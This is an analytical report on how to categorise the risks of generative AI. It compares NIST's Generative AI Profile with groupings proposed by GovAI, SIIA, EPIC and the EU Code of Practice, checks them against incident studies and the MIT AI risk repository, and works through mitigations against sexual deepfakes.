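The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which correspond to four of NIST's twelve risks. Bengio and colleagues now leave such concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. An organisation that adopted the 2026 headings unchanged would therefore have no entry for those four risks, but it would gain entries for job losses and loss of control, two of the risks that GovAI had asked NIST to add.

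Only malicious use is defined by an actor, although the three classes look like an actor-based grouping. A malfunction is defined by what went wrong, and a systemic risk by how widely the effects spread. One event can therefore belong to two classes. If a popular chatbot gives bad tax advice in Swahili, that is a malfunction, and if most Swahili speakers come to rely on it, the effect is also systemic.

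In practice, NIST's footnote and GovAI's actor table still agree on most risks. Eight of the twelve are in matching classes, if technical risks count as the match for non-malicious users. Data Privacy matches in one of its three places. The remaining three risks are in different classes:

| Risk | GovAI's actor table | NIST's footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI Configuration | Non-malicious actors | Misuse by humans |
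| Intellectual Property | Malicious actors | Ecosystem or societal risks |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | AI ecosystem actors | Technical or model risks |

GovAI's placement of Human-AI Configuration is better, given NIST's final definition. The best placement for the other two risks, intellectual property and the value chain, depends on what the reader wants to do. A brand owner looking for counterfeiters would expect to find intellectual property under malicious actors, but NIST's description is mostly about copyrighted works in training data, which is an issue for the whole industry. For the value chain, GovAI's placement is more useful to a purchasing manager who needs to question suppliers, while NIST's is more useful to an engineer who has to test an outside component.

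Bengio and colleagues write mainly for policymakers, and the three classes suit that audience because police forces deal with crime, product regulators with faulty systems and labour ministries with lost jobs. The "malfunction" class is less useful to a developer, because it doesn't indicate whether to change the training data, the scoring or the interface.

### Sorting by the qualities of trustworthy AI

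SIIA (2024) proposed to start from what a good system should be like. The parent framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and SIIA matched eleven of the draft's twelve risks to them:

| Characteristic | Risks in the draft Profile |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Confabulation; Information Integrity |
| Safe | Information Security; CBRN Information; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations |
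| Secure and resilient | Intellectual Property; Information Security; Value Chain and Component Integration |
| Explainable and interpretable | Confabulation; Human-AI Configuration; Information Integrity |
| Privacy-enhanced | Data Privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Human-AI Configuration |
| Accountable and transparent | Value Chain and Component Integration; Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Intellectual Property |

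The exception was Environmental, which SIIA thought NIST should handle separately.

SIIA gave three reasons. First, the characteristics apply to all kinds of AI, whereas a separate list for generative AI seemed to recommend a different way of managing risk. A bank that already checks its credit-scoring software for reliability and fairness could put a chatbot through the same process. Second, the characteristics should need fewer updates than a list of risks. SIIA gave the example of copyright, where US courts and the Copyright Office were still working out how the law applies to generative AI. A system would still have to be accountable even if a ruling changed what counts as infringement. Third, a common scheme makes it easier to work with other governments. NIST had already matched its framework to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

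These are good reasons for a company that runs one compliance process for many products, but the table is less useful for choosing a mitigation. SIIA placed the eleven risks in 21 positions, and only CBRN Information and Data Privacy appear once. Each characteristic also describes a desired result, not how to achieve it. The hospital can write "valid and reliable" into a contract and test whether the chatbot meets that standard. But if the chatbot fails, the heading does not show whether the developer, the supplier or the doctors should act.

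NIST used a version of this idea in the final Profile by tagging each risk with the characteristics it affects. The tags are too broad to work as categories. "Safe" applies to at least nine of the twelve risks, so filtering by it barely shortens the list, and Human-AI Configuration has six of the seven tags. NIST and SIIA also judged some risks differently. SIIA put Data Privacy under one characteristic, while NIST put it under four. NIST linked environmental damage to safety and accountability, while SIIA linked it to none of the characteristics.

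SIIA's other proposal is easier to combine with GovAI's groupings. SIIA asked NIST to start with the system's characteristics, such as its architecture, training, uses and openness, and then fit the actions to them. Openness ranges from a closed model through paid access to published weights. A company that builds a model for its own staff faces different risks from one that offers a chatbot to the public. NIST's final text lists several of these characteristics as reasons why risks vary, but it doesn't match actions to them. A company can use these characteristics to set aside the risks that don't apply to its system before it sorts the rest.

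### Sorting by harm

EPIC also wanted to connect generative AI with older kinds of AI, but through the harm people suffer. It recommended that NIST treat generative AI risks as extensions of the risks in the parent framework and of EPIC's own typologies of AI harm. EPIC reasoned that many measures work across technologies, including collecting less data, assessing a system's impact in advance, and red teaming. If a chatbot and an older scoring program can both wrongly deprive people of benefits, an agency can use the same impact assessment for both.

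Sorting by harm shows who is harmed. GovAI's actor table lists only people who contribute to a harm, so it leaves out the benefits claimant and the residents near a data centre. The drawback is that one kind of harm can have unrelated causes. A customer can lose money to a fraudster's email or to a chatbot's bad tax advice, and a phone call from the bank before a large transfer would help only with the fraud.

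Some problems also harm no one immediately. EPIC asked NIST to add a risk of data degradation, in which generated content degrades the data used to train later models. People are hurt only if those models then perform worse, so data degradation is a risk driver by GovAI's definition. NIST's final Profile discusses a similar effect, model collapse, under Harmful Bias and Homogenization rather than as a separate entry.

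The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) avoids this difficulty by listing harms and their sources separately. Developers can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of the most capable models, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

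The Code divides the sources of these risks into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as making things up (confabulation) or showing bias. Affordances and other sources depend on the model's surroundings, such as the tools it can use, how the developer releases it and how many people use it. The Code therefore treats confabulation as a source of risk, while NIST lists it as a risk itself.

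In a case of harmful manipulation, for example, a model may be able to write persuasive messages, tend to flatter its users, and have access to millions of them. The developer can train it not to flatter, limit how many messages an account sends, or restrict who gets the most persuasive version. Each measure addresses a different source of the harm, so the developer doesn't have to decide which source is the real one. GovAI's advice to list risk drivers separately would have much the same effect.

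The Code also separates cyber offence from the theft of a model's weights, which it covers in a commitment on security. GovAI had wanted NIST to make the same split. But the Code is written for a few large developers. It has no category for the decisions a hospital or law firm makes, and bias or false statements matter in this chapter mainly when they contribute to very large-scale harm.

### NIST's revision in late 2026

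NIST is revising the parent framework, not the Profile. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the January 2023 framework. gHale (2026) reports in the news article *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, so organisations that already use the framework won't have to change much. In the draft, NIST pays more attention to generative AI and agents, matches the functions more closely to the AI lifecycle, and clarifies organisations' roles in managing risk. The last two changes bring the framework closer to specifying when to act and who should act, which is what GovAI wanted from the risk list.

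The revision is also partly political. NIST had earlier announced that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The instruction didn't mention the Profile, but three of the Profile's risks cover related subjects: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. If NIST applied the instruction to the Profile too, GovAI's compute category would lose its clearest entry, Environmental Impacts. This weakens SIIA's argument that categories tied to the framework need fewer updates, although the unchanged functions and subcategories support it.

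NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* still presents the July 2024 Profile as the agency's guide to generative AI risks. It also announces an April 2026 concept note for another companion, which would cover critical infrastructure. NIST is taking comments on the draft framework until 8 February 2027.

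## How the twelve risks and recorded incidents fall into the categories

Murray and colleagues presented their groupings separately. Crossing the lifecycle table with the actor table gives a grid of nine cells, which isn't in the submission but follows directly from its placements.

| Stage | Malicious users | Non-malicious users | AI ecosystem actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Intellectual Property (9) | Data Privacy (4) | Environmental (5); Value Chain and Component Integration (12) |
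| Deployment and usage | CBRN Information (1); Information Security (8); Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content (10) | Confabulation (2); Dangerous or Violent Recommendations (3) | None |
| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | Information Integrity (7) | Human-AI Configuration (6); Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization (11) | None |

Seven of the nine cells contain a risk, and none contains more than three. A risk's stage doesn't determine its actor, because each row would then have only one filled cell. Guessing malicious users as the actor every time would be right for five of the twelve risks, the best possible score without other information. Knowing each risk's stage would raise the best score only to seven. The two groupings therefore provide largely different information, so a company learns something by using both.

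Part of this difference arises because a risk's stage and actor labels can describe different events. Intellectual Property is in the cell for malicious users at the design stage, when the model has no users yet. The stage label fits a developer who trains on protected pictures, but the actor label fits a counterfeiter who later uses the model to generate a famous cartoon character. Data Privacy has the same problem. If both labels had to describe the collection of training data, these two risks would move to the ecosystem column, and the stage alone would then give the right actor for nine of the twelve risks. The actor label would still be useful after release, where it distinguishes a propagandist from a pupil who copies a date the model made up.

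The two empty cells are also misleading, because ecosystem actors cause harm after a model's release. For example, a data centre uses water every day it runs the model, and a supplier can secretly change the model behind a service. A company that uses the grid as a checklist should fill in these cells itself.

### Where a risk arises, where harm appears and where someone can stop it

GovAI took its three stages from the CETaS paper by Janjeva and colleagues, but the two sort some of the same dangers differently. The CETaS paper puts security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or develop new weapons, in the design, training and testing stage. GovAI puts CBRN Information and Information Security at deployment.

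The disagreement is mostly about whether to place a risk at the stage where the dangerous capability arises or the stage where the harm occurs. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and Janjeva and colleagues note that developers can already identify some of the dangerous ones then. GovAI places the risk where the harm occurs, since instructions for a weapon hurt nobody until someone gets them from the model and uses them. The CETaS paper isn't entirely consistent. It sorts risks by the stage "at which they may occur" but is also meant to show where they "become most prominent", which can be much later. It lists malicious use separately under deployment, so the danger of weapons appears at two stages, and it acknowledges that some risks cut across its categories.

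Neither placement necessarily shows where someone can stop the harm. The answers to all three questions can differ, as in these cases:

| Case | Where the risk arises | Where harm appears | Where someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous | Training, when the model learns from specialist papers | After release, when someone acts on the answer | Training, by filtering out the papers; release, by vetting users |
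| A thief copies a model's weights | Development, when security is weak | Whenever the thief or a buyer uses the copy | Before the theft, since nobody can recall a copy |
| A model meant to find cancer drugs picks ones that also kill healthy cells | Design, when the developer specifies the goal badly | Treatment, if a patient takes the drug | Testing, by outside experts; later, in a drug trial |
| A data centre draws water from a dry region | Training and operation | Training and operation | Before construction, by choosing another site |

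The cancer drug is an invented example that Janjeva and colleagues use to argue for strict testing by outsiders. It shows why listing a risk under a single stage can mislead. A hospital that saw the risk only under "treatment" would rely on its doctors to catch a mistake the developer made years earlier.

Murray and colleagues recommend GovAI's lifecycle grouping because it separates mitigating actions by time, so each risk should be listed at the stages when someone can act on it. CBRN Information therefore belongs under training as well as deployment, because the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering the training data removes some dangerous knowledge. A developer who first looked at this risk at deployment would have missed that chance. GovAI's placement matters much less to a hospital or a shop, which can do nothing before release except question its supplier. If a table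 has room for only one stage, the best choice is the earliest one at which its intended reader can act.

### Splitting the hard cases

Murray and colleagues also gave NIST advice on how to draw up a list of risks, and it explains most of the awkward placements. Their advice to split any risk whose parts need wholly different mitigations applies to both Data Privacy and Intellectual Property. If someone splits them along the lines of the earlier examples, each part fits one cell:

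| Draft entry | Part | Stage | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy | A developer trains on personal data without consent | Design, training and testing | Ecosystem |
| Data Privacy | An employee pastes a client's file into a chatbot | Deployment and usage | Non-malicious user |
| Data Privacy | A stranger gets a chatbot to reveal a home address | Deployment and usage | Malicious user |
| Intellectual Property | A developer trains on protected pictures without permission | Design, training and testing | Ecosystem |
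| Intellectual Property | A designer unknowingly gets a logo that resembles a trademark | Deployment and usage | Non-malicious user |
| Intellectual Property | A counterfeiter generates a famous cartoon character | Deployment and usage | Malicious user |

Splitting the two entries into six makes the list longer, but it is worthwhile as long as it separates work that different people would do. The team that collects training data can get consent, a manager can teach staff what not to paste, and security testers can try to extract addresses. Dividing pasted files further, into contracts and medical notes, would add entries without changing anyone's job.

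Information Security needs to be split, because it combines attacks that a model makes easier with poor protection of the model's weights, which Murray and colleagues count as a missing safeguard rather than a risk. Splitting it also resolves much of the conflict with CETaS over where the entry belongs. Janjeva and colleagues are mainly concerned with protecting a model and its training data, which has to start during development. GovAI places the entry at deployment, which suits the attacks because they begin once people can use the model.

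Value Chain and Component Integration would leave the grid because it is a risk driver. A separate list of drivers could link it to each risk it worsens. Murray and colleagues give limited scientific understanding of models as another example of a driver. A developer that can't explain why its model behaves as it does will find most of the twelve risks harder to manage, but that problem doesn't belong in any single row.

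Overlap between entries matters most when a company uses the list to assign owners. It does little harm when a team only wants to think of everything that could go wrong, because seeing a risk twice is better than missing it. Murray and colleagues pointed out that Dangerous or Violent Recommendations and Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization both covered unwanted output, and suggested limiting the second entry to inequality and discrimination. NIST made a similar change in the final Profile by moving hateful content from the second entry to the first.

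They also asked NIST to state the scope of its list, including the types and severity of harm, the region and the time period it covers. The time period can determine whether a category is needed. If the list covered only effects within the next 12 or 24 months, one of the options they mention, there would be little reason to include a row for longer-term diffusion.

### What went wrong in 499 incidents

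Incident records allow a partial check on these placements, because a real event has particular causes and victims. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study of generative AI described here. It sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by what failed, what harm followed and who suffered it.

The Carnegie Mellon University team combined two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept only the cases in which a generative system was at fault. They left out a third collection, run by the OECD, because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the cases. They then coded the rest independently, met periodically to compare their answers and settled every disagreement by discussion. They don't report how often they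 disagreed, so readers can't tell how many of the judgements were close.

For each incident, the coders could record up to two harms, up to two harmed parties and as many failures as applied. The failures fell into four groups:

| Source of the failure | Incidents | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems with how developers collected and used data (86); poor training data (25) |
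| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); output that didn't suit the context, such as gibberish (36); giving in to prompts designed to break the system (19) |
| Release | 9 | Uses that the developer should have foreseen (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23) |

Undisclosed or unwelcome use means using AI where people expected human work, such as when a student submits a generated essay. Improper use means relying on AI for a professional task without checking the result. About 60% of the incidents involved at least one failure in how people used the system, and about 40% involved malicious use.

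Real events are easier to sort than NIST's headings. The counts for individual failures add up to 557, so if each of the 499 incidents had at least one failure, at most 58 had more than one. The overlap is small partly because the coders looked for whatever contributed most directly to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this kind of focus on the last step before the harm. For example, the coders would record a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate as malicious use. But every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind such pictures was built on an open-source model, so the earlier decision to release that model also mattered.

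The stage assigned to a failure again depends on whether one classifies it by its source or by where people encounter it. Li and colleagues count hallucination under development and evaluation because the fault is in the model, whereas GovAI puts Confabulation under deployment. Reclassifying the 56 hallucination incidents to match GovAI's table would increase the share attributed to use.

### Why the victims are mostly other people

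In most of the incidents, the harm fell on people or organisations that hadn't chosen to deal with the AI system. Li and colleagues distinguish those who interact with a system (its users and developers) from outsiders, such as the subject of a fake video, a magazine flooded with generated stories, or society as a whole.

The number of malicious uses explains much of this. A fraudster uses the tool successfully, and the purpose is to harm someone else. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li and Bickersteth, describes two men in China who turned photographs of faces into moving videos and used them to get past a tax authority's facial recognition system. They then issued fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million), profiting at the tax authority's expense.

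Loss of autonomy was the most frequent category of harm, with 178 incidents. Of these, 108 involved impersonation or identity theft, and 69 involved the loss of rights over someone's work or likeness. In all but one of the 178, the victim was someone other than the user. Political and economic harm came next, with 106 incidents, nearly all of which affected society at large. The failure that most often harmed users was hallucination.

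One event can harm both groups. A lawyer in Colorado, Zachariah Crabill, filed a motion that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Li and Bickersteth record two failures, hallucination by the model and improper use by the lawyer, who didn't check the cases. They also record two victims. Crabill's reputation suffered, and the client lost a fair chance in court when the judge denied the motion. In GovAI's actor table, this would be a risk from a non-malicious user, which is correct but leaves out the client.

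That omission matters because customers who are harmed have some influence over a company, since they can complain, ask for a refund or switch to a competitor. Someone whose face appears in a fake video usually has no contract with the company that made the software. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to protect outsiders unless regulators or other outside bodies create one. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of harm, though they didn't measure what developers spend on protecting each group.

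Two of their coding rules could have exaggerated the pattern. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the most severe, judged partly by how many people each one affected. They could therefore record a threat to an election and leave out one user's embarrassment. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong. These rules may change some totals but can't account for 198 cases of malicious use.

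By contrast, an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system and that most harm was unintentional. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, citing research on speech generators that also found that most victims weren't the people using the system. That is plausible, since loan-scoring software, for example, can't imitate a chief executive's voice. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so some of the difference may come from the method.

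The kind of failure also depends heavily on the type of output. Hallucination was common among systems that produce text, which account for 219 of the incidents, while malicious use was the most common failure for pictures, video and audio. A company that sells voice cloning can therefore expect its incidents to fall mainly in the malicious column of GovAI's table, whereas one that sells a chatbot for summarising documents will mostly deal with unintended errors.

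### Matching the incidents to NIST's list

Li and colleagues sorted their incidents by codes rather than by NIST's twelve risks, but many of the codes have a close counterpart among those risks. The matches below are approximate, and one incident can count in more than one row.

| Risk in the draft Profile | Closest code | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | None | None |
| Confabulation | Hallucination | 56 |
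| Data Privacy | Disclosure; secondary use; exposure | 10; 8; 3 |
| Environmental | Pollution; excessive energy consumption | 1; 1 |
| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance; addiction | 1; 1 |
| Information Integrity | Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Information Security | Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Intellectual Property | Loss of intellectual property, copyright or personality rights | 69 |
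| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexualisation | 46 |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Toxic content; stereotyping; unfair distribution of capabilities | 48; 12; 10 |

Dangerous or Violent Recommendations has no close match, because Li and colleagues coded such cases by the harm that followed. Value Chain and Component Integration also has no close match, as expected for a risk driver.

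The most common single harm, impersonation, has no entry of its own in NIST's list. A cloned voice that tricks an employee into paying a fraudster falls partly under Information Security and partly under Information Integrity, so a bank might look for it in either place. Two of the six risks that Murray and colleagues proposed to add would help. Their entry for persuasion and deception mentions fraud, and their entry for election interference covers fake video, audio and text meant to influence voters. The 95 cases of political manipulation are a good reason to add the election entry. Another proposed addition, job losses from automation, matches only one incident. That is weak evidence against including it, because an employer that gradually stops hiring produces no sudden event for a newspaper to report.

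### Risks described in documents

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the most recent full analysis of the MIT AI Risk Repository, covers 1,725 risks described in 74 published frameworks and classifications. For the 1,480 risks with enough detail to sort by cause, the researchers recorded who or what causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

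| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | An AI system, 42%; people, 38%; both together or unclear, 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes, 35%; no, 35%; not specified, about 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment, 13%; after deployment, 62%; both or not specified, 25% |

"Intentional" here means that the risk is an expected result of a person or an AI system pursuing a goal, which is broader than GovAI's "malicious". The large share of risks attributed to AI systems has no direct counterpart in GovAI's actor table, where every actor is a person or an organisation. Anyone converting these risks to GovAI's scheme would have to decide whether to assign each one to the user, the developer or the supplier.

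These percentages are shares of risk descriptions, not of events. If twenty frameworks each describe a model that pursues its own goals, the repository can contain twenty entries even if no such model has ever harmed anyone. The similarity between the 62% share after deployment and the 60% of incidents that involved a failure of use means little, because the first figure depends on what experts chose to write about and the second on what reporters noticed. Slattery and colleagues do not claim that 13% is the right amount of attention for risks before deployment. That would depend on how frequent and severe those risks are, which the repository does not record.

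The sorting itself is also open to doubt. Slattery and colleagues didn't have every risk coded twice, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. They acknowledge that dividing time into before and after deployment is a simplification, because some developers keep retraining and updating a model after its release. The documents also use the same words differently. In one framework, "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data, and in another it refers to freedom from government surveillance. The same problem made Data Privacy hard to place in GovAI's tables.

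*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far such categories overlap. It reports a test in which a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the repository's risks into its seven subject areas and agreed with the human coders on 83% of them. Many of the disagreements were hard to call errors. For example, the human coders put an ideal system used for a purpose its creators didn't intend under system failures, while GPT-4o put it under misuse. Two departments that divide their work by these categories could easily disagree in the same way.

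Rao and colleagues then compared three sources: the repository, which had 967 risks at the time; 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database; and model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. The incidents involved all kinds of AI. The sources differ considerably:

| Subject | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
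| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and technical failures made up about four fifths of the risks that developers listed in model cards, but half of the incidents. These figures need some caution because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and most contained only the unfilled template. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who lists only the risks of its own model will tend to miss what other people do with it. This is a practical reason to add an actor label to a list sorted by stage or by training input.

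The gap for socioeconomic and environmental harm has a different explanation. Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to give such harm more weight than the news does, because it develops slowly and is hard to trace to one system. The AI Incident Database includes the MIT scheme of entity, intent and timing among its taxonomies, so researchers can label events and documents the same way. Shared labels would make the comparison more consistent, but they couldn't add events that nobody reported.

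### Harm that incident records miss

Both collections that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. Slow harms don't fit that definition, such as a region losing its groundwater over ten years or workers in a profession gradually losing the ability to work without AI. This probably explains why the data include only two environmental incidents and one case of over-reliance. Anyone who judged the Environmental and Human-AI Configuration risks by these counts could wrongly conclude that both are negligible.

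Other harm happens on a specific date but stays private. Companies have little reason to publish problems they find while designing and testing a model, and no general duty to do so. An employee who uses a chatbot without permission will usually hide it, even if the result contains mistakes. Fake videos of politicians, in contrast, make good news stories because readers understand them at once. Press coverage therefore probably inflates the share of malicious use among recorded incidents and reduces the share of failures in design and development, though nobody knows by how much.

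The number of incidents also isn't a rate. To compare the dangers of hallucination and voice cloning, a company would need to know how often people used each kind of system, and the databases don't contain that. Li and colleagues caution that their data show only which failures and harms occur together. In the Colorado case the connection is clear, but many reports are too brief to establish whether the failure caused the harm.

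Incident counts are least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of someone using a chatbot to start an epidemic is 1% a year. The chance that a three-year record contains no such event is then 0.99³, or about 97%. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected toll would still be 10,000 deaths a year. A company that ranked NIST's twelve risks by the number of incidents would put CBRN Information at the bottom. To judge that risk, the company has to test what its model can explain to someone with no scientific training, and estimate how many people might try to use the answer.

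## Whether a category points to the right mitigation

GovAI's lifecycle table lists CBRN Information under deployment and usage, but one of the best measures against it, filtering the training data, happens much earlier. Even if a table places every risk sensibly, readers who rely on it can look for mitigations at the wrong stage.

### Upstream and downstream

Kangeter distinguishes between where a risk arises and where it can be mitigated, using terms from a working group that IST convened in January 2024. Upstream risks result from a model's training and development. One example is capability overhang, in which a model has abilities that its developers didn't foresee. Downstream risks, such as malicious use, result from how people interact with the model. Upstream mitigations target the model's development and training before deployment. Downstream mitigations target its release, fine-tuning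 by third parties, the applications people build on it, and user interaction.

A risk can be mitigated upstream or downstream, wherever it originates. A developer can deal with unforeseen abilities upstream, by testing more widely before release, or downstream, by giving the model to a few customers first and watching how they use it. It can deal with voice-cloning fraud upstream, by training the model not to imitate real people, or downstream, by closing the fraudster's account.

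One member of the working group warned that the framing needs care, because the same two words apply to both risks and measures. The others agreed but thought the extra detail would lead to better-targeted measures. They also thought that if someone sued the developer of an open model, a list of upstream risks might help establish which harms the developer should have foreseen. Kangeter concedes that the framing is reductive, much like the division of models into open and closed.

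A grouping puts each risk in one category, but the measures against that risk may be carried out in several. A reader who looks up the risk will easily find only the measures that belong to the same category as the risk. If *k* of the *n* useful measures do, the category points to *k/n* of them. A grouping could point to every useful measure only if all the measures against each risk fell in a single category.

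### Sexual deepfakes of real people

Sexual deepfakes are a good test because many parties can act against them. They are fake nude or sexual images of identifiable people who didn't consent, and they fall under the Profile's risk of Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content. NIST notes that the images disproportionately harm women and sexual minorities, and can lead to substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. It adds that the websites and apps that make them have grown from niche forums into automated, large-scale businesses.

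In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

In January 2026 the social network X came under pressure because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs posted on the site. X first limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying customers, who could still make the pictures. Days later it announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

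These events, NIST's suggested actions and Kangeter's list provide at least seven measures:

- **Training data.** A developer can remove abusive images before training. NIST cites a report that found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in several common training datasets. But it also warns that a capable model trained on clean data can still produce fake nudes, so filtering probably helps less here than it does with pathogens.
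- **Model behaviour.** The developer can train the model to refuse requests to undress someone.
- **Product design.** The company that offers the model can check requests and finished pictures with a filter, or block a whole type of edit, as X did.
- **User accounts.** The same company can close the accounts of people who keep trying.
- **App stores.** Kangeter points out that app stores, as well as developers, can restrict what applications may do with a model. A store could refuse any app that exists to undress people.
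- **Platform removal.** A social network can take the picture down, whichever model produced it.
- **Law.** Prosecutors can charge the person who published it. Kangeter prefers existing laws where they fit, because the authorities can use them at once.

GovAI places this risk under deployment and usage in its lifecycle table and under malicious users in its actor table. In the AI triad, it could reasonably go under data, because the model was trained on pictures of bodies, or under algorithms, because the developer chose which requests the model would fulfill. The table below marks a measure as "shown" if someone looking in the risk's category would probably think of it.

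| Measure | Lifecycle: deployment and usage | AI triad: data or algorithms | Actor: malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove abusive images from training data | Hidden | Shown, if the risk is under data | Hidden |
| Train the model to refuse | Hidden | Shown, if the risk is under algorithms | Shown |
| Filter requests and pictures | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
| Close accounts | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
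| Keep the apps out of app stores | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Remove pictures from platforms | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Prosecute the publisher | Shown | Hidden | Shown |

The lifecycle category points to five of the seven measures, the actor category to four and the triad to one. These scores depend on the choice of measures. Dividing the work on training data into several steps would raise the triad's score and lower the other two. Still, the gaps are informative. A reader who thinks about malicious users will consider how to limit, exclude or punish them, but may forget the app store and the social network, which are not malicious. Together, the lifecycle and actor tables cover everything except the training data, which only the triad suggests.

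The result changes if the model is open, as it was for every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind the fake nudes in their incidents. Someone who runs such a model at home has no account to close, and can switch off the filter and train away the refusals. Four measures remain: cleaning the training data, keeping the apps out of stores, removing the pictures and prosecuting the publisher. The lifecycle category points to three of these, but the actor category points only to prosecution. A manager who relied on the actor table would have a reasonable plan for closed models but very little for open ones, which people seem to use most for making fake nudes.

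The measures that remain also have limits. Platforms usually start removing a picture only after the victim has found it, and by then other people may have copied it. The Take It Down Act punishes publication, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes a picture but doesn't share it. X was unusual in controlling both the chatbot and the network where the pictures spread. More often, the developer, the app's maker and the social network are separate companies, and a category such as "deployment and usage" doesn't identify which of them should act.

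### How the Profile links risks to actions

Murray and colleagues advised NIST to recognise that risks and actions often have a "many-to-many relationship", in which one action can reduce several risks and one risk can call for several actions. For example, they said the draft's action to regularly review provenance techniques, such as watermarks and signed metadata, should be tagged Intellectual Property as well as Information Integrity. A newspaper can use these techniques to check whether a photograph is genuine, and an illustrator can use them to prove that someone copied a drawing.

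NIST's final tables confirm that many actions serve more than one risk. The subcategory GOVERN 6.1 covers policies for third parties, such as suppliers. It has ten actions:

| Action | Number of risk tags |
|---|---|
| Classify generated content by the third-party rights attached to it | 3 |
| Hold joint training on good practice with third parties | 1 |
| Measure how well provenance work with third parties succeeds | 2 |
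| Write contracts that cover ownership, quality, security and provenance | 3 |
| Assess and monitor the risks from each supplier | 5 |
| Reserve the right to evaluate a third party's processes | 1 |
| List third parties with access to content, and approved suppliers | 1 |
| Record the changes that third parties make to content | 3 |
| Extend the checks on vendors before a purchase | 6 |
| Update acceptable use policies to cover outside tools and staff | 2 |

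Seven of the ten actions have more than one tag, and the ten have 27 tags between them. In MANAGE 3.2, on monitoring pre-trained models, six of the nine actions have more than one tag. If NIST had filed each action under a single risk, a privacy officer could easily have missed the vendor checks because they were under Intellectual Property.

Fourteen actions in the final Profile are tagged Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content. They are spread across all four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and every one is also tagged with another risk. A company therefore can't give sexual deepfakes to one team with a separate set of tasks. Environmental Impacts is much simpler, with four actions, three of which have no other tag. This helps explain why GovAI's compute category, where that risk was the clearest entry, looked so tidy.

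Some useful links between actions and risks are still missing. NIST suggests compiling statistics on policy violations and take-down requests, but tags this action only for intellectual property and bias, even though deepfake victims also request take-downs. Its action on reviewing content that users report as problematic also lacks a tag for this harm. In the final version, the action on measuring how well provenance methods work still has only the Information Integrity tag, two months after GovAI pointed out the same omission in the draft.

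Tagging about 200 actions against twelve risks would take roughly 2,400 separate judgements, which someone would have to revise whenever the actions changed. Even a complete set of tags would show only that an action is relevant to a risk. The vendor checks have six tags but may reduce each risk only slightly. A good filter might prevent most of the fake nudes that a closed service would otherwise produce. To choose between the two, a manager needs an estimate of how much each would help and what it would cost.

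### Sorting the measures themselves

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) started from the measures instead of the risks. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, they collected 831 measures from 13 documents, 203 of them from the final Profile. They tried sorting the measures in several ways, including by lifecycle stage, by actor and by the risk each measure addresses. The structure that fitted the most measures combined lifecycle stages with a division between technical measures and those aimed at people's behaviour. They then revised this structure three times as they added documents.

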